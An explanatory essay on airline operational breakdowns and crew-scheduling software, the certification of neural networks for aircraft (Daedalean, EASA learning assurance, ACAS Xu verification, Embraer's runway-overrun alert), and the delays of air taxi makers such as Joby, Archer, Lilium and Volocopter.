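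Southwest still had aircraft and pilots, but it lost track of where its crews were. Late cancellations left crews in the wrong cities faster than its scheduling software could reassign them. Pilots and flight attendants phoned in to report their locations, often waiting for hours, while staff tried to match crews to aircraft by hand. By the time staff had a plan, some of the crews in it had run out of legal duty time. Southwest eventually cut its schedule to about a third for several days to get crews back in position.

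The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) announced a penalty 30 times larger than any the department had previously imposed for consumer protection violations. Southwest had to pay only $35 million of it to the Treasury. The rest was credit for vouchers and frequent-flyer points. The department put the total at over $750 million, including more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. Southwest also lost revenue while its aircraft were on the ground.

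The department found that Southwest had failed to answer customers' calls, tell them promptly about cancellations, or refund them on time. It made no finding about the crew software. A separate investigation looked at whether the airline's schedule had been unrealistic, but the department closed it without reaching a conclusion. Southwest's management told senators that the airline had also lacked enough equipment for extreme cold. The pilots' union said it had warned about the scheduling technology for years.

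Delta's breakdown began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026) reports that the breakdown affected 1.3 million customers and cost the airline $500 million. Other large American airlines recovered much sooner. Delta's crew-tracking system, like Southwest's, could not catch up with the changes.

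Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, accusing it of gross negligence for releasing an update it had not properly tested. CrowdStrike replied that Delta had turned down its help and that the airline's decisions and ageing technology had slowed its recovery. Microsoft also suggested that Delta had failed to modernise. Delta said it had spent billions of dollars on technology and had been hit harder because it relied heavily on Windows and CrowdStrike. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed.

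Delta and CrowdStrike each have a good case about a different part of the cost. CrowdStrike's update almost certainly caused the crash. But American and United used CrowdStrike too, so the update alone can't explain why Delta took several days longer than they did to recover. Delta's heavier reliance on the affected computers may explain some of the difference, and the weakness of its crew system may explain the rest.

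No official investigation has settled how to divide the blame. The Transportation Department opened an inquiry into Delta's treatment of passengers within days of the outage. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), the Trump administration closed it in November 2025 without seeking a penalty, and this became public only the following June. Delta said the department had cited the airline's care for its customers, including refunds, hotels and meals.

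### Old software and new entrants

Some of the best evidence that airlines suffer from old software rather than from too much haste comes from Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United. In Stratechery's *An Interview with United CEO Scott Kirby About Tech Transformation*, he said that United had spent several hundred million dollars replacing programs from the 1960s, and that it was almost impossible to get anything done with the old ones. His account does not show that a modern software company would do better.

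Kirby also described a week of storms and air traffic problems at Newark during which United struggled to reassign its crews. Cancelling 200 flights, with about six crew members on each, meant 1,200 phone calls. At three minutes a call, that is 60 hours of work, even if everyone answers the first time. The crew desk staff were spending 95% of their time on the phone. When Kirby asked why they did not send texts, they said the union contract required a call. Three months later, United was using automated calls.

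Automated calling was not new, and the old mainframe had not prevented anyone from using it. United had to change a habit that had grown up around a contract. An outside software company could have supplied the calling program, but it would have needed someone at United with the authority to make crew scheduling use it.

United replaced its core systems piece by piece and had only the last pieces left when Kirby spoke. He said this had avoided serious trouble because staff could fairly easily go back to the old version of a single piece. He thinks other airlines have not done the same because nobody can show the return on the investment in advance. Kirby is a chief executive praising his own decisions, but his account fits what happened at Air Canada. Airlines keep old software partly out of caution and partly because they would rather spend the money elsewhere.

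The second half of the argument is weaker. CrowdStrike, a successful modern software company, caused the outage by sending an update to all its customers at once. It later promised to release such updates in stages, the kind of caution that software companies often find frustrating in airlines. Better crew software would probably have shortened both breakdowns, but a more careful release would have prevented most of the damage in the second.

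A technology entrant that started its own airline could avoid old software, but one that sells to an existing airline has to work with the systems already in place. Oliver Wyman's *Airlines need more than new tech to cut disruption impacts*, published in July 2026, reports that large operational technology programmes take from 18 months to 10 years and may still not deliver what the airline wanted. It attributes this more to poor data, badly designed workflows and differences between union contracts than to the tools. Oliver Wyman sells advice on these matters, so it has a reason to stress them, but United's phone calls are a good example of such problems.

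### AI in airline operations

Airlines already use AI for some of this work. United uses cameras and AI to work out what caused a delay, and language models to write the messages that explain it to passengers. It has also used decades of records on storms around Denver to build a tool that estimates which routes will stay open and the best order for bringing aircraft in. Kirby said the tool could make the airport dramatically more efficient, but that the FAA's systems could not take in the data. United got some benefit anyway, though he gave no figures for delays or cancellations avoided.

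Smaller operators report similar uses. Aviation International News' *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) describes a November panel where Matt Liotta of FlyExclusive, a private charter company, discussed a forecasting tool that flags late flights and the tight connections that will follow. If a crew reports a fault that will ground the aircraft after landing, planners can start rearranging later flights while it is still in the air. Another panellist, Daniel Harris, said that three people at his charter brokerage did work that would have taken eight or ten people three years earlier. This is the most concrete gain reported on the panel, but it is his own estimate, and a broker arranges flights but does not operate them.

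Liotta does not trust AI with anything that has to be right every time. An AI model might be 99.99% accurate, he said, but some things in aviation "have to be 100%". At an airline with 5,000 flights a day, 99.99% accuracy would mean a mistake on one flight every two days. An airline can tolerate that error rate when predicting delays, but not when applying duty limits, which neither an airline nor a pilot may knowingly exceed.

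Ordinary software can easily check duty limits. An AI model can propose a new plan for the whole airline, and a conventional program can then reject any assignment that breaks Part 117. Liotta recommends a similar arrangement, in which the model calls a program that always returns the same output for the same input. But the check is only as reliable as the crew records it uses, and Southwest lost those records.

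Kirby expects AI to do almost everything in United's operations centre better than people can, partly because he thinks it is easy to define what the airline wants. The choice over the Tulsa flight suggests that defining this is harder than he makes it sound. Somebody has to decide how many late arrivals are as bad as one cancellation, and whether to count on a tired captain's agreement. But AI could be very useful without making the final choice. If it showed a manager at five o'clock, rather than half past seven, that the Tulsa crew would probably run out of time, the manager would have two and a half more hours to find another crew.

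## Getting a neural network approved for the cockpit

An airline can let an AI model propose crew assignments because a conventional program can check each one against the duty limits. But nobody knows how to write a conventional program that reliably tells whether a camera image contains a runway, or whether a speck near the horizon is another aircraft, so engineers use neural networks for these jobs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The best-documented attempt to certify one for crewed aircraft is by Daedalean, a company founded in Zürich in 2016.

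### Daedalean's plan

Daedalean developed its first product, PilotEye, with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. PilotEye uses a camera to find nearby aircraft, birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. It is most useful for spotting gliders and other traffic that does not broadcast its position. A second product finds the runway in the camera image and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it, as a backup for other navigation systems.

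Regulators had no method for approving either product, so Daedalean helped write one. With EASA, it produced two reports, totaling more than 200 pages, on adapting the existing assurance rules to neural networks. According to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the agency used findings from both reports in its first guidance on machine learning, which it released for comment in April 2021. Daedalean also flight-tested its landing aid with the FAA, which published a 140-page report on the work in 2022.

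In December 2021 Daedalean applied for a supplemental type certificate for traffic detection. By April 2022 both regulators had issued papers on how they would treat the application. In a roadmap from about that time, Daedalean expected level C approval for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023. It planned to raise the landing system to level B in 2024, so that the system could land the aircraft by itself in an emergency. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean also planned a much more autonomous system for electric air taxis by 2028.

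Starting with warnings was sensible. Level C is for software whose failure would be major but not hazardous. A pilot whose traffic detector misses a glider is no worse off than a pilot without a detector, unless the pilot looks out of the window less because of it.

### Why DO-178C fits neural networks badly

DO-178C assumes that developers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by weights, adds up the results, typically replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the sums to the next layer of the network, which repeats the process. Developers can easily trace this code to requirements, but they can learn almost nothing from it about what the network will do.

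A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in *Daedalean PilotEye*, an AOPA article for private pilots, that there were "too many parameters for a human to control and trace".

The coverage tests also lose most of their value. To process a single image, the program calculates every neuron, so it executes every statement. The main decision in the code is whether a sum is negative, and across thousands of neurons this will almost certainly be true for some and false for others. Since that decision has only one condition, one image can satisfy even the level A criterion for this part of the program. A network with random weights, which could not find a runway, would pass just as easily.

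Developers can't fix this by writing better requirements. "Find the runway" is too vague to test against, and anyone who could define a runway precisely in pixels would not need a neural network. The training images take the place of precise requirements and, as Goodloe pointed out, may be the only specification the network has. A wrongly labelled image is therefore a mistake in the requirements. If none of the images show snow-covered runways, a requirement is missing, and reviewing the code will not reveal it.

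Daedalean addressed one common worry by fixing the network's weights before installation, so the network does not learn in flight and always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, but a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so engineers still have to predict how the network will handle new images.

The mismatch is less serious for less critical software. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that made machine learning fit conventional assurance up to level C for a few uses, such as reading runway signs. It concludes that the standard methods are not enough above that level.

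### A detector that is wrong once in a thousand images

Suppose a runway detector gives a wrong position in one image out of a thousand, and the aircraft makes one landing per flight hour. If acting on a wrong position could cause a crash, the aircraft must not do so more than about once in a billion landings.

A camera takes many images during an approach, so an engineer might let the system act only when it gets the same result from three images in a row. If the system misreads one image in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that it misreads all three is one in a billion.

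But three images taken within a second show the same runway in the same light. Suppose that in one landing out of 2,000, low sun on wet tarmac makes the detector wrong in every image, and that random errors affect about one image in 2,000. The detector is still wrong in about one image per thousand overall, but the three-image rule now fails in at least one landing out of 2,000, which is 500,000 times too often. Requiring 300 images to agree would not help, because the sun would make the detector wrong in all 300.

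More generally, let p be the share of images that the detector gets wrong, and c the share of those errors whose cause affects the whole approach. However many images the system combines, it will fail in at least about p × c of landings. If p is one in a thousand, c has to be below one in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to examine about three million errors without finding one with such a cause. At one error per thousand images, they would need three billion images, each from a different landing. That is the same impossible total we got for ordinary software using the 3/n rule.

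Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding extra images. A second camera beside the first is exposed to the same sun glare, but an infrared camera may be affected differently. Gouverneur told Scerri, in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025), that Daedalean's traffic detector already used radio signals from other aircraft and that the company had begun adding infrared. Someone still has to show how often two sensors fail together, for instance in fog.

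A warning system needs much less testing. Showing that a major failure is rare enough takes about 300,000 hours without one. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could do this in a year. Daedalean was collecting data with one aeroplane and one helicopter, which would take 150 years if each flew 1,000 hours a year. Recordings make the testing more feasible because engineers can run a new version of the network on old footage, as long as they have not used that footage to improve it.

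### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is the evidence, covering data, training and testing, that a machine-learned component does what it is meant to do. EASA and Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process in their first joint report, which EASA described as a major step towards defining learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests of larger and larger parts. The W adds a loop in the middle for data and training.

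For a runway detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers state what the detector must do, in which conditions, and what images they need.
2. They collect and label the images, check that these represent the conditions, and set some aside for testing.
3. They train the network and measure its errors on images it was not trained on.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may round off the weights, and check that it still performs as well.
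5. They test the installed system against the original requirements, and other people review the data and the training.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers the implementation half of the process. An appendix addresses whether graphics processors, the chips that usually run neural networks, could meet existing rules for aircraft electronics.

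This process should catch many ordinary mistakes, such as testing the network on images it was trained on, but it cannot show that the data includes every kind of runway. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data than on the data already used. Such limits are weak at the failure rates aviation requires, and they hold only if the images in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test images.

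It was also hard to decide what evidence should satisfy each objective. EASA had to manage a separate two-year research project, described in its *Artificial Intelligence*, to find concrete ways of complying. DO-178C has similar theoretical weaknesses, but it has decades of good results behind it, while learning assurance has almost none so far.

### The operating domain

A test result is useful only if the test conditions resemble those in service. Developers therefore state an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A landing aid's domain might include daylight, paved runways, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles.

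*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the list of operating conditions from the relations between them. An expert can usually give the permitted range of landing speeds, but describing how landing speed varies with wind, visibility and all the other conditions at once is much harder. Ten conditions with five ranges each can combine in almost ten million ways. Many of those combinations never occur, but nobody has a complete list of the ones that do.

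One solution is to derive the domain from recorded data. A program gives each recorded situation a similarity αᵢ to the new one, between 0 and 1, and combines these values as 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…. If two recorded landings each have a similarity of 0.5 to the present one and all the others have 0, the result is 0.75. The present landing is inside the domain if the result reaches a chosen threshold.

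This gives engineers a clear, repeatable boundary, which they could also use in flight to detect that the aircraft has left the domain. But it doesn't guarantee that the detector works inside the domain, and it covers only the conditions somebody measured. If the data include wind and visibility but not glare, a landing into the sun may appear to be inside the domain. A second neural network could look for unfamiliar images, but the researchers excluded that option because the second network would need its own training, assurance and operating domain.

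### ACAS Xu and formal verification

Collision avoidance was an easier problem for researchers because they already had a table of the desired answers. The ACAS X systems choose their advice from tables that engineers calculate in advance. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table of turning advice took up more than two gigabytes even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of about 180, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues. A recent flight management computer has half a gigabyte of memory, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

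Researchers then tried formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a range instead of testing a sample. The prototype had 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero. If engineers knew which each neuron did, they could treat the network as a set of linear equations and check it easily. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 a tool called Reluplex made the problem manageable by splitting it into cases only where necessary. Researchers used it to prove, for example, that for inputs within stated ranges, the network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

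That was an advance, because testing could not have covered every point in those ranges. But in the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network can also have every property researchers thought to check and still give bad advice in situations those properties don't cover. And a proof about the network doesn't show that the aircraft's sensors are reporting the other aircraft's position correctly.

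The method helps much less with cameras. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a runway", so engineers cannot fully specify what they would need to prove. They can prove that slightly brightening or darkening a particular image will not change the network's answer, but a network that is consistently wrong about the image would pass that test too. Nor can they check every possible image, because even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ forms.

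### Monitors and safety nets

Another remedy is to accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and use something simpler to catch its errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues tested a version of this, called a safety net, on simplified collision-avoidance tables. They compared the network with the table at every entry and stored the entries where the two disagreed. In flight, the program would first look for the current situation among these exceptions and use the network's answer only if it found no stored one.

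In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a short list of exceptions gave the right answers for the rest. Together, the networks and the list were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turning advice, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

The guarantee of 100% correctness applies only to those entries. Real aircraft also fly at distances and angles between them, where the comparison did not check the network. An earlier study covered continuous ranges, but only by fixing both aircraft's speeds and considering a single moment in the encounter, and it still required 304,000 separate regions. The simplified tables are also up to 10,000 times smaller than the full ones. Christensen and colleagues have made a good case for using neural networks to compress a known answer, but a camera system has no table of known answers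 to compress.

For a landing aid, a conventional monitor could compare the network's runway position with a satellite position and a stored map. If they disagreed, the monitor would warn the pilot or switch to another form of navigation. If the network were wrong once in a thousand landings and the monitor caught 999 of every 1,000 errors, an error would go undetected once in a million landings.

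A camera is most valuable when the satellite signal is missing, but the monitor then has nothing to compare it with. Daedalean had demonstrated this use of a camera on a helicopter flight of about 130 kilometres, which navigated without satellites and ended with camera guidance for landing. The fallback must also be safe. Abandoning a landing is usually easy, but it is much harder for an aircraft low on fuel.

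### The first approval, and what happened to PilotEye

In December 2025 Brazil's regulator, ANAC, announced that it had approved an Embraer system that uses neural networks. The system warns pilots if the aircraft may be unable to stop before the end of the runway. ANAC wrote a special condition for it. The networks' weights are frozen, and the system cannot operate the aircraft's controls.

EASA approved Embraer's runway-overrun system for the E2 family of airliners in July 2026. *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family* (De Vries, 2026) does not mention neural networks, and *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (AIN, 2026) refers only to "predictive algorithms". But both say the European approval followed ANAC's, so it is very likely the same system. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had also expected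 the agency's first AI approvals to be for runway-overrun warnings, then traffic detection.

So at least one learned component has approval for a safety function in a crewed airliner. Whether the function is safety-critical is debatable. If the warning doesn't come, the pilots must judge the landing themselves, as they did before, but a false warning could make them abandon a good landing. No learned component appears to have civil approval to fly a crewed aircraft, or to do anything else whose failure alone would be catastrophic.

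Embraer had several advantages over Daedalean. Its system works from measurements such as speed, weight and configuration, and engineers can calculate a stopping distance from those without a neural network. ANAC explained that Embraer chose the networks because they calculate quickly and need little memory, which suggests that they replaced a slower calculation that needed more memory, much as in ACAS Xu. Embraer also knew the aircraft and held its type certificate. It had a ready market too, because rules such as UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* require such a system on large airliners that enter service from 2026.

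Daedalean kept pushing back its target date for certification. In February 2024 it told AIN (2024) that it aimed to certify PilotEye by the end of that year or early in 2025. By June 2025 the target for PilotEye and a helicopter version was the end of 2025, and AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits. The first two audits in such a series normally examine the plans and the development work. The third, which was due to begin that summer, normally examines verification, the hardest part for a neural network.

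Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025, and the sale closed that December for 180 million Swiss francs. Warwick's *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* described Destinus as a hypersonic-aircraft startup that had turned to uncrewed aircraft. By autumn 2026, Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* was calling it a missile and drone developer. ASDNews (2025) reported that civil work would continue, but that the purchase would speed up military uses such as navigation without satellites and target-seeking for interceptors. Neither Daedalean nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval for PilotEye since the sale closed.

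Slow officials do not seem to be the main reason for this. Both regulators set out their approach within four months of the application, and in 2025 the company still had half the audits to pass, so it did not have a finished, verified product awaiting approval. However, working out with two regulators what would count as verification must have taken some of the time, and the first applicant has to pay for that. Gouverneur said that Daedalean was already very active in military markets that do not require certification. Selling the company to a drone manufacturer may have been a good result for its owners, but private pilots still have no certified PilotEye.

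### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA (2026) sorts AI that interacts with people into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person and can act under supervision, and Level 3 may act with little or no human involvement. PilotEye and Embraer's warning system are both Level 1.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for assurance, human oversight and ethics at the first two levels. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, which is to apply these requirements to particular parts of aviation.

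On 3 June 2026, EASA followed with a concept paper that extended its guidance to Level 3 and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The paper is a draft for consultation and does not authorise anyone to remove a pilot. But companies do not have to wait for final rules, because EASA already applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

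The detailed industry standard is also unfinished. ED-324, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to guide the development of machine-learned aircraft systems. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE formed a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) listed a target completion date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* later moved the target to 31 December 2026, with supporting material and an analysis of reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

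Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. It also quotes the argument that, instead of requiring new forms of assurance, engineers should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That is reasonable for a warning system that engineers can test thoroughly, but it does not help with functions so critical that nobody can observe enough behaviour to show they are safe. The American research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although the research it covers ended in September 2024.

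The case-by-case method lets the first applicant start before anyone has agreed on general rules. It also makes that applicant work out much of the method, which later competitors can use. A published standard would divide that work more fairly, but one written before anyone has much certification experience may require the wrong evidence.

### Using AI to do the certification work

AI may shorten certification even if regulators never approve it to control aircraft. Much of the work under DO-178C is writing documents and checking them against each other, which suits current AI well. Xcert AI, a tool that helps engineers with certification requirements, was among ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, though that doesn't show that it saves time.

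EASA is fairly permissive about such tools. If somebody independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may need no approval. If engineers rely on its output in safety-related work without such a check, they must show that the tool is good enough for the risk. An AI model could therefore draft a thousand tests for engineers to review, though reviewing them might take up much of the time saved.

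Mathematical proofs avoid much of that problem. An AI model can search for a proof that a program meets its formal specification, and a small conventional program can check each step. Engineers then need to trust only the checker, not the model. This could make formal verification affordable for far more ordinary aircraft software. It would help less with a runway detector, because there is no complete specification to prove the detector meets.

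The time AI could save also depends on how much of a project is paperwork. Suppose certification takes four years, with two spent on documents and reviews and two on flight tests and other physical work that cannot overlap with them. If AI makes the paperwork ten times faster, the project still takes about two years and two months. That is a little over half the original time, which might have made a real difference to a company of Daedalean's size. Simulation could also replace some of the flying if engineers can show that the simulator is realistic.

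Errors can also be correlated, as with the runway images. If the same model writes the requirements, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can appear in all three, and the tests will pass. A second copy of the same model would hardly provide the independent checking that DO-178C requires at the higher levels.

AI may be more useful for checking engineers' work than for producing it. An engineer could ask a model to look for failures that a safety assessment has missed, such as all the cockpit effects of a false reading from a single angle-of-attack vane. This kind of review might have changed the hazard rating of MCAS, and a bad suggestion would take the engineer a few minutes to dismiss.

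## What air taxi and delivery drone companies promised and what they delivered

Daedalean hoped to have its most autonomous system ready for electric air taxis by 2028. Most of these aircraft take off like a helicopter and then fly on a wing like an aeroplane, and the industry calls them eVTOLs, for electric vertical take-off and landing. They are late too, and Joby and Archer, the two best-known American manufacturers, do not yet carry paying passengers in one. Delivery drones are a useful comparison because the same regulators oversee them but nobody is on board.

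### Uber's plan

In October 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber published *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation*, a 98-page plan for a service it called Elevate. Manufacturers would supply the aircraft, and Uber would bring the customers and the app. A trip from San Francisco's Marina to San Jose, which could take two hours by car, would take 15 minutes by air. Uber thought this was achievable "in the coming decade" if regulators, designers and cities cooperated.

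In April 2017, Uber said it expected to deploy flying taxis in Dallas-Fort Worth and Dubai by 2020, Fortune (2017) reported. The 2020 flights would be experimental, and customers would start flying in 2023, according to AIAA's *Making Aerial Ride Sharing a Reality* (2017). One supplier, Aurora, planned to deliver 50 aircraft for testing by 2020, GeekWire reported.

Uber quoted an early price of $1.32 per passenger mile and thought a 45-mile shared flight might eventually cost as little as $21. For the $21 fare, Uber assumed that there would be no pilot on board and that each aircraft would cost $200,000, which would require building about 5,000 a year. At the time, manufacturers worldwide built roughly 1,050 civil helicopters a year. Blade, a helicopter service in New York, has advertised seats from Manhattan to Kennedy airport from $195, or about $14 a mile.

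Uber was more realistic about certification. It wrote that a conventional small aircraft needed two to three years for a type certificate and another year for factory approval, but that a new kind of aircraft might take four to eight years in all. One tiltrotor, the AW609, had taken as long as 20 years. Counting from 2016, service in 2023 was within the four-to-eight-year range, but only for a manufacturer ready to apply almost immediately. Uber acknowledged that no manufacturer had yet demonstrated a commercially viable aircraft of the kind it wanted. Joby, the eventual front runner, applied in 2018.

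Uber also underestimated how safe regulators would want the aircraft to be. It aimed for 0.3 deaths per 100 million passenger miles, half the rate for driving, and thought regulators might not require the aircraft to be much safer than cars. At 150 miles an hour with two passengers, that target equals about one death per million flight hours. In 2019 EASA published special conditions for these aircraft. For those carrying paying passengers, it wanted each type of catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, the same rate as for an airliner. Even a hundred such types of failure would together cause no more than about one accident in ten million hours.

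### Uber's exit and three failures

Business Chief's *Uber unveils flying taxi prototype at Elevate summit* reports that Uber dropped its first target, a 2020 test in Dubai, but still forecast service in Los Angeles and Dallas in 2023. In December 2020 Joby took over Uber Elevate in a deal that included a $75 million investment from Uber, so in effect Uber paid Joby to take the project. Uber had no aircraft of its own for a regulator to reject. The pandemic had badly hurt its main business, and it was getting rid of expensive long-term bets.

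Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, funded Kitty Hawk, and Sebastian Thrun, who had started Google's driverless-car project, ran it. In 2018 the company talked of starting commercial flights in New Zealand within about three years. It built several different aircraft, including a single-seater for flying over water, and put one of them into a joint venture with Boeing called Wisk. In September 2022 Kitty Hawk announced that it was closing, with little explanation. It had never brought a passenger aircraft to market, and given Page's wealth, a shortage of money is an unlikely reason.

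The German company Lilium listed on the American stock market in 2021 with a plan to start service in 2024. It had raised more than $1 billion by the time it ran out of money and filed for insolvency in October 2024. Lilium blamed a German parliamentary committee's decision, made shortly before, not to support a government loan guarantee. A rescue fell through, and the company filed again in February 2025. It had flown large demonstrator aircraft by remote control but never with a pilot on board.

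Lilium's design was also unusually demanding because it used about thirty small fans instead of a few large propellers. The ideal power needed to hover is T√(T/2ρA), where T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air and A the total area swept by the propellers or fans. Cutting that area to a tenth about triples the power needed. Uber had pointed out in 2016 that designs like Lilium's would need substantially more power for takeoff and landing. They have less drag in cruise, but the battery has to supply the extra power every time the aircraft lands.

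Volocopter, another German company, chose a simpler aircraft with 18 rotors, no wing and two seats. It wanted to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but did not get its type certificate in time, a delay its chief executive blamed partly on an American supplier. It flew a demonstration at Versailles without passengers and filed for insolvency that December. The owner of Diamond Aircraft, an established maker of small aeroplanes, bought the business in 2025, reportedly for about €10 million.

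Volocopter's case is evidence that unclear rules were not the main obstacle. EASA had published its special conditions five years before the Olympics, and Volocopter had worked closely with the agency.

### Batteries and motor failures

Uber's design mission was two 50-mile trips on one charge, each taking 20 minutes at 150 miles an hour. Uber assumed that the aircraft must also carry enough energy for a short detour and another 30 minutes in the air, longer than either trip, in case of bad weather or a closed landing site. Half an hour of extra fuel adds fairly little weight to a kerosene aircraft, but batteries are so heavy for the energy they hold that the reserve leaves less capacity for passengers or reduces the aircraft's range.

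Uber argued that a 20- or 30-minute reserve made little sense for short flights over a city with many places to land, and it hoped to persuade the FAA with simulations and test flights. In 2024 the FAA granted part of what Uber had wanted. When the weather is clear enough to fly by sight, an aircraft that can land vertically anywhere along its route may use the 20-minute helicopter reserve, which is still as long as one of the planned trips.

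Uber also expected battery cells that stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram within about five years. Its four-seat aircraft needed a 140-kilowatt-hour battery, which would weigh about 455 kilograms with those cells and 30% extra weight for the casing. The cells that manufacturers use in electric aircraft have stayed closer to 300 watt-hours per kilogram, which makes the same battery about 150 kilograms heavier, roughly the weight of two adults.

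Vertical flight also makes failures more dangerous. If a helicopter's engine stops, the pilot can usually let the fall keep the rotor spinning and use that spin to cushion the landing. An aircraft with several small propellers generally can't do this, and it can't glide until it is moving fast enough for its wing to carry it.

Designers rely on spare motors in case one fails. Suppose an aircraft has six propellers that together produce 15% more thrust than its weight. If one fails, the remaining five can lift only 96% of the weight. The flight computer may also have to shut down the opposite propeller to keep the aircraft level, and four propellers can lift only 77%. But Uber noted that electric motors can give at least 50% extra power for a minute or two before they overheat, which brings the four back to 115%. The aircraft can then land if there is somewhere to land in that time.

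Extra motors protect an aircraft only if motors fail one at a time. Suppose an aircraft has six motors, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and losing two would bring it down. There are 15 possible pairs, so if failures are independent, two motors fail in the same hour about 1.5 times in a billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand also takes out a second motor, for example through a shared battery, this happens about 60 times in a billion hours, or forty times as often. In February 2022, a remotely flown Joby prototype crashed in California during a high-speed test after a propeller blade came off and the damage spread to other propellers. In August 2023, the British company Vertical Aerospace lost a remotely piloted prototype when it deliberately switched off one motor in a hover and a blade then came off another propeller. Nobody was hurt in either crash, and finding such failures is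 the purpose of these tests.

### An aircraft that fitted no category

Regulators had rules for small aeroplanes and for helicopters, but few for aircraft that switch between the two in flight. The FAA at first planned to treat the winged designs as small aeroplanes under Part 23 of its regulations, with special conditions for vertical flight. Joby and the agency agreed on a set of rules on that basis in 2020.

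In the spring of 2022 the FAA decided to certify air taxis as a special class called powered-lift instead of as aeroplanes. Section 21.17(b) of its rules, which covers special classes, lets it assemble requirements for each design from several existing rulebooks. The FAA made the change partly because classing the aircraft as aeroplanes would not have settled what licence their pilots needed or which operating rules applied. It finished its criteria for Joby's aircraft in March 2024 and for Archer's that May, and issued the rules for training pilots and operating the aircraft that October.

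Changing the route after several years of work hurt the applicants. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that gaps in the rules and disagreement within the FAA had hindered progress. But the new route, section 21.17(b), was the one Uber had expected in 2016, so the change should not have surprised everyone. Joby said at the time that it did not expect the change to delay its programme. It would probably have said that anyway to reassure investors, but later events support the claim, because Joby still had a great deal of testing to do when the FAA finished its criteria and pilot rules.

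### Joby and Archer at the end of 2026

Joby divides its FAA certification into five stages. By February 2024 it had completed the first three, which settle the applicable rules, the methods for showing compliance, and the detailed plans. The fourth involves testing and analysing parts and systems. In late 2025 Joby said it had completed about 70% of its share of that stage and the FAA had completed more than half of its own. In the fifth, FAA pilots fly the aircraft in tests that count towards the type certificate.

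Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) announced that the company was entering this last stage and expected to begin flight testing in 2026. In July 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*, Joby had "a finite amount of work" left before the official flight tests could start. In early November, it postponed its first commercial flights to 2027.

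AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) describes the steps left before Joby's aircraft can be certified. FAA pilots will start training on the aircraft in the first half of 2027, and Joby plans to finish its own flight tests in the same period. The official flight tests come next and typically take six to 18 months. Joby has not announced a date for its type certificate, but if the official tests begin in the middle of 2027 and nothing goes wrong, it could have the certificate between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, nine or ten years after it applied.

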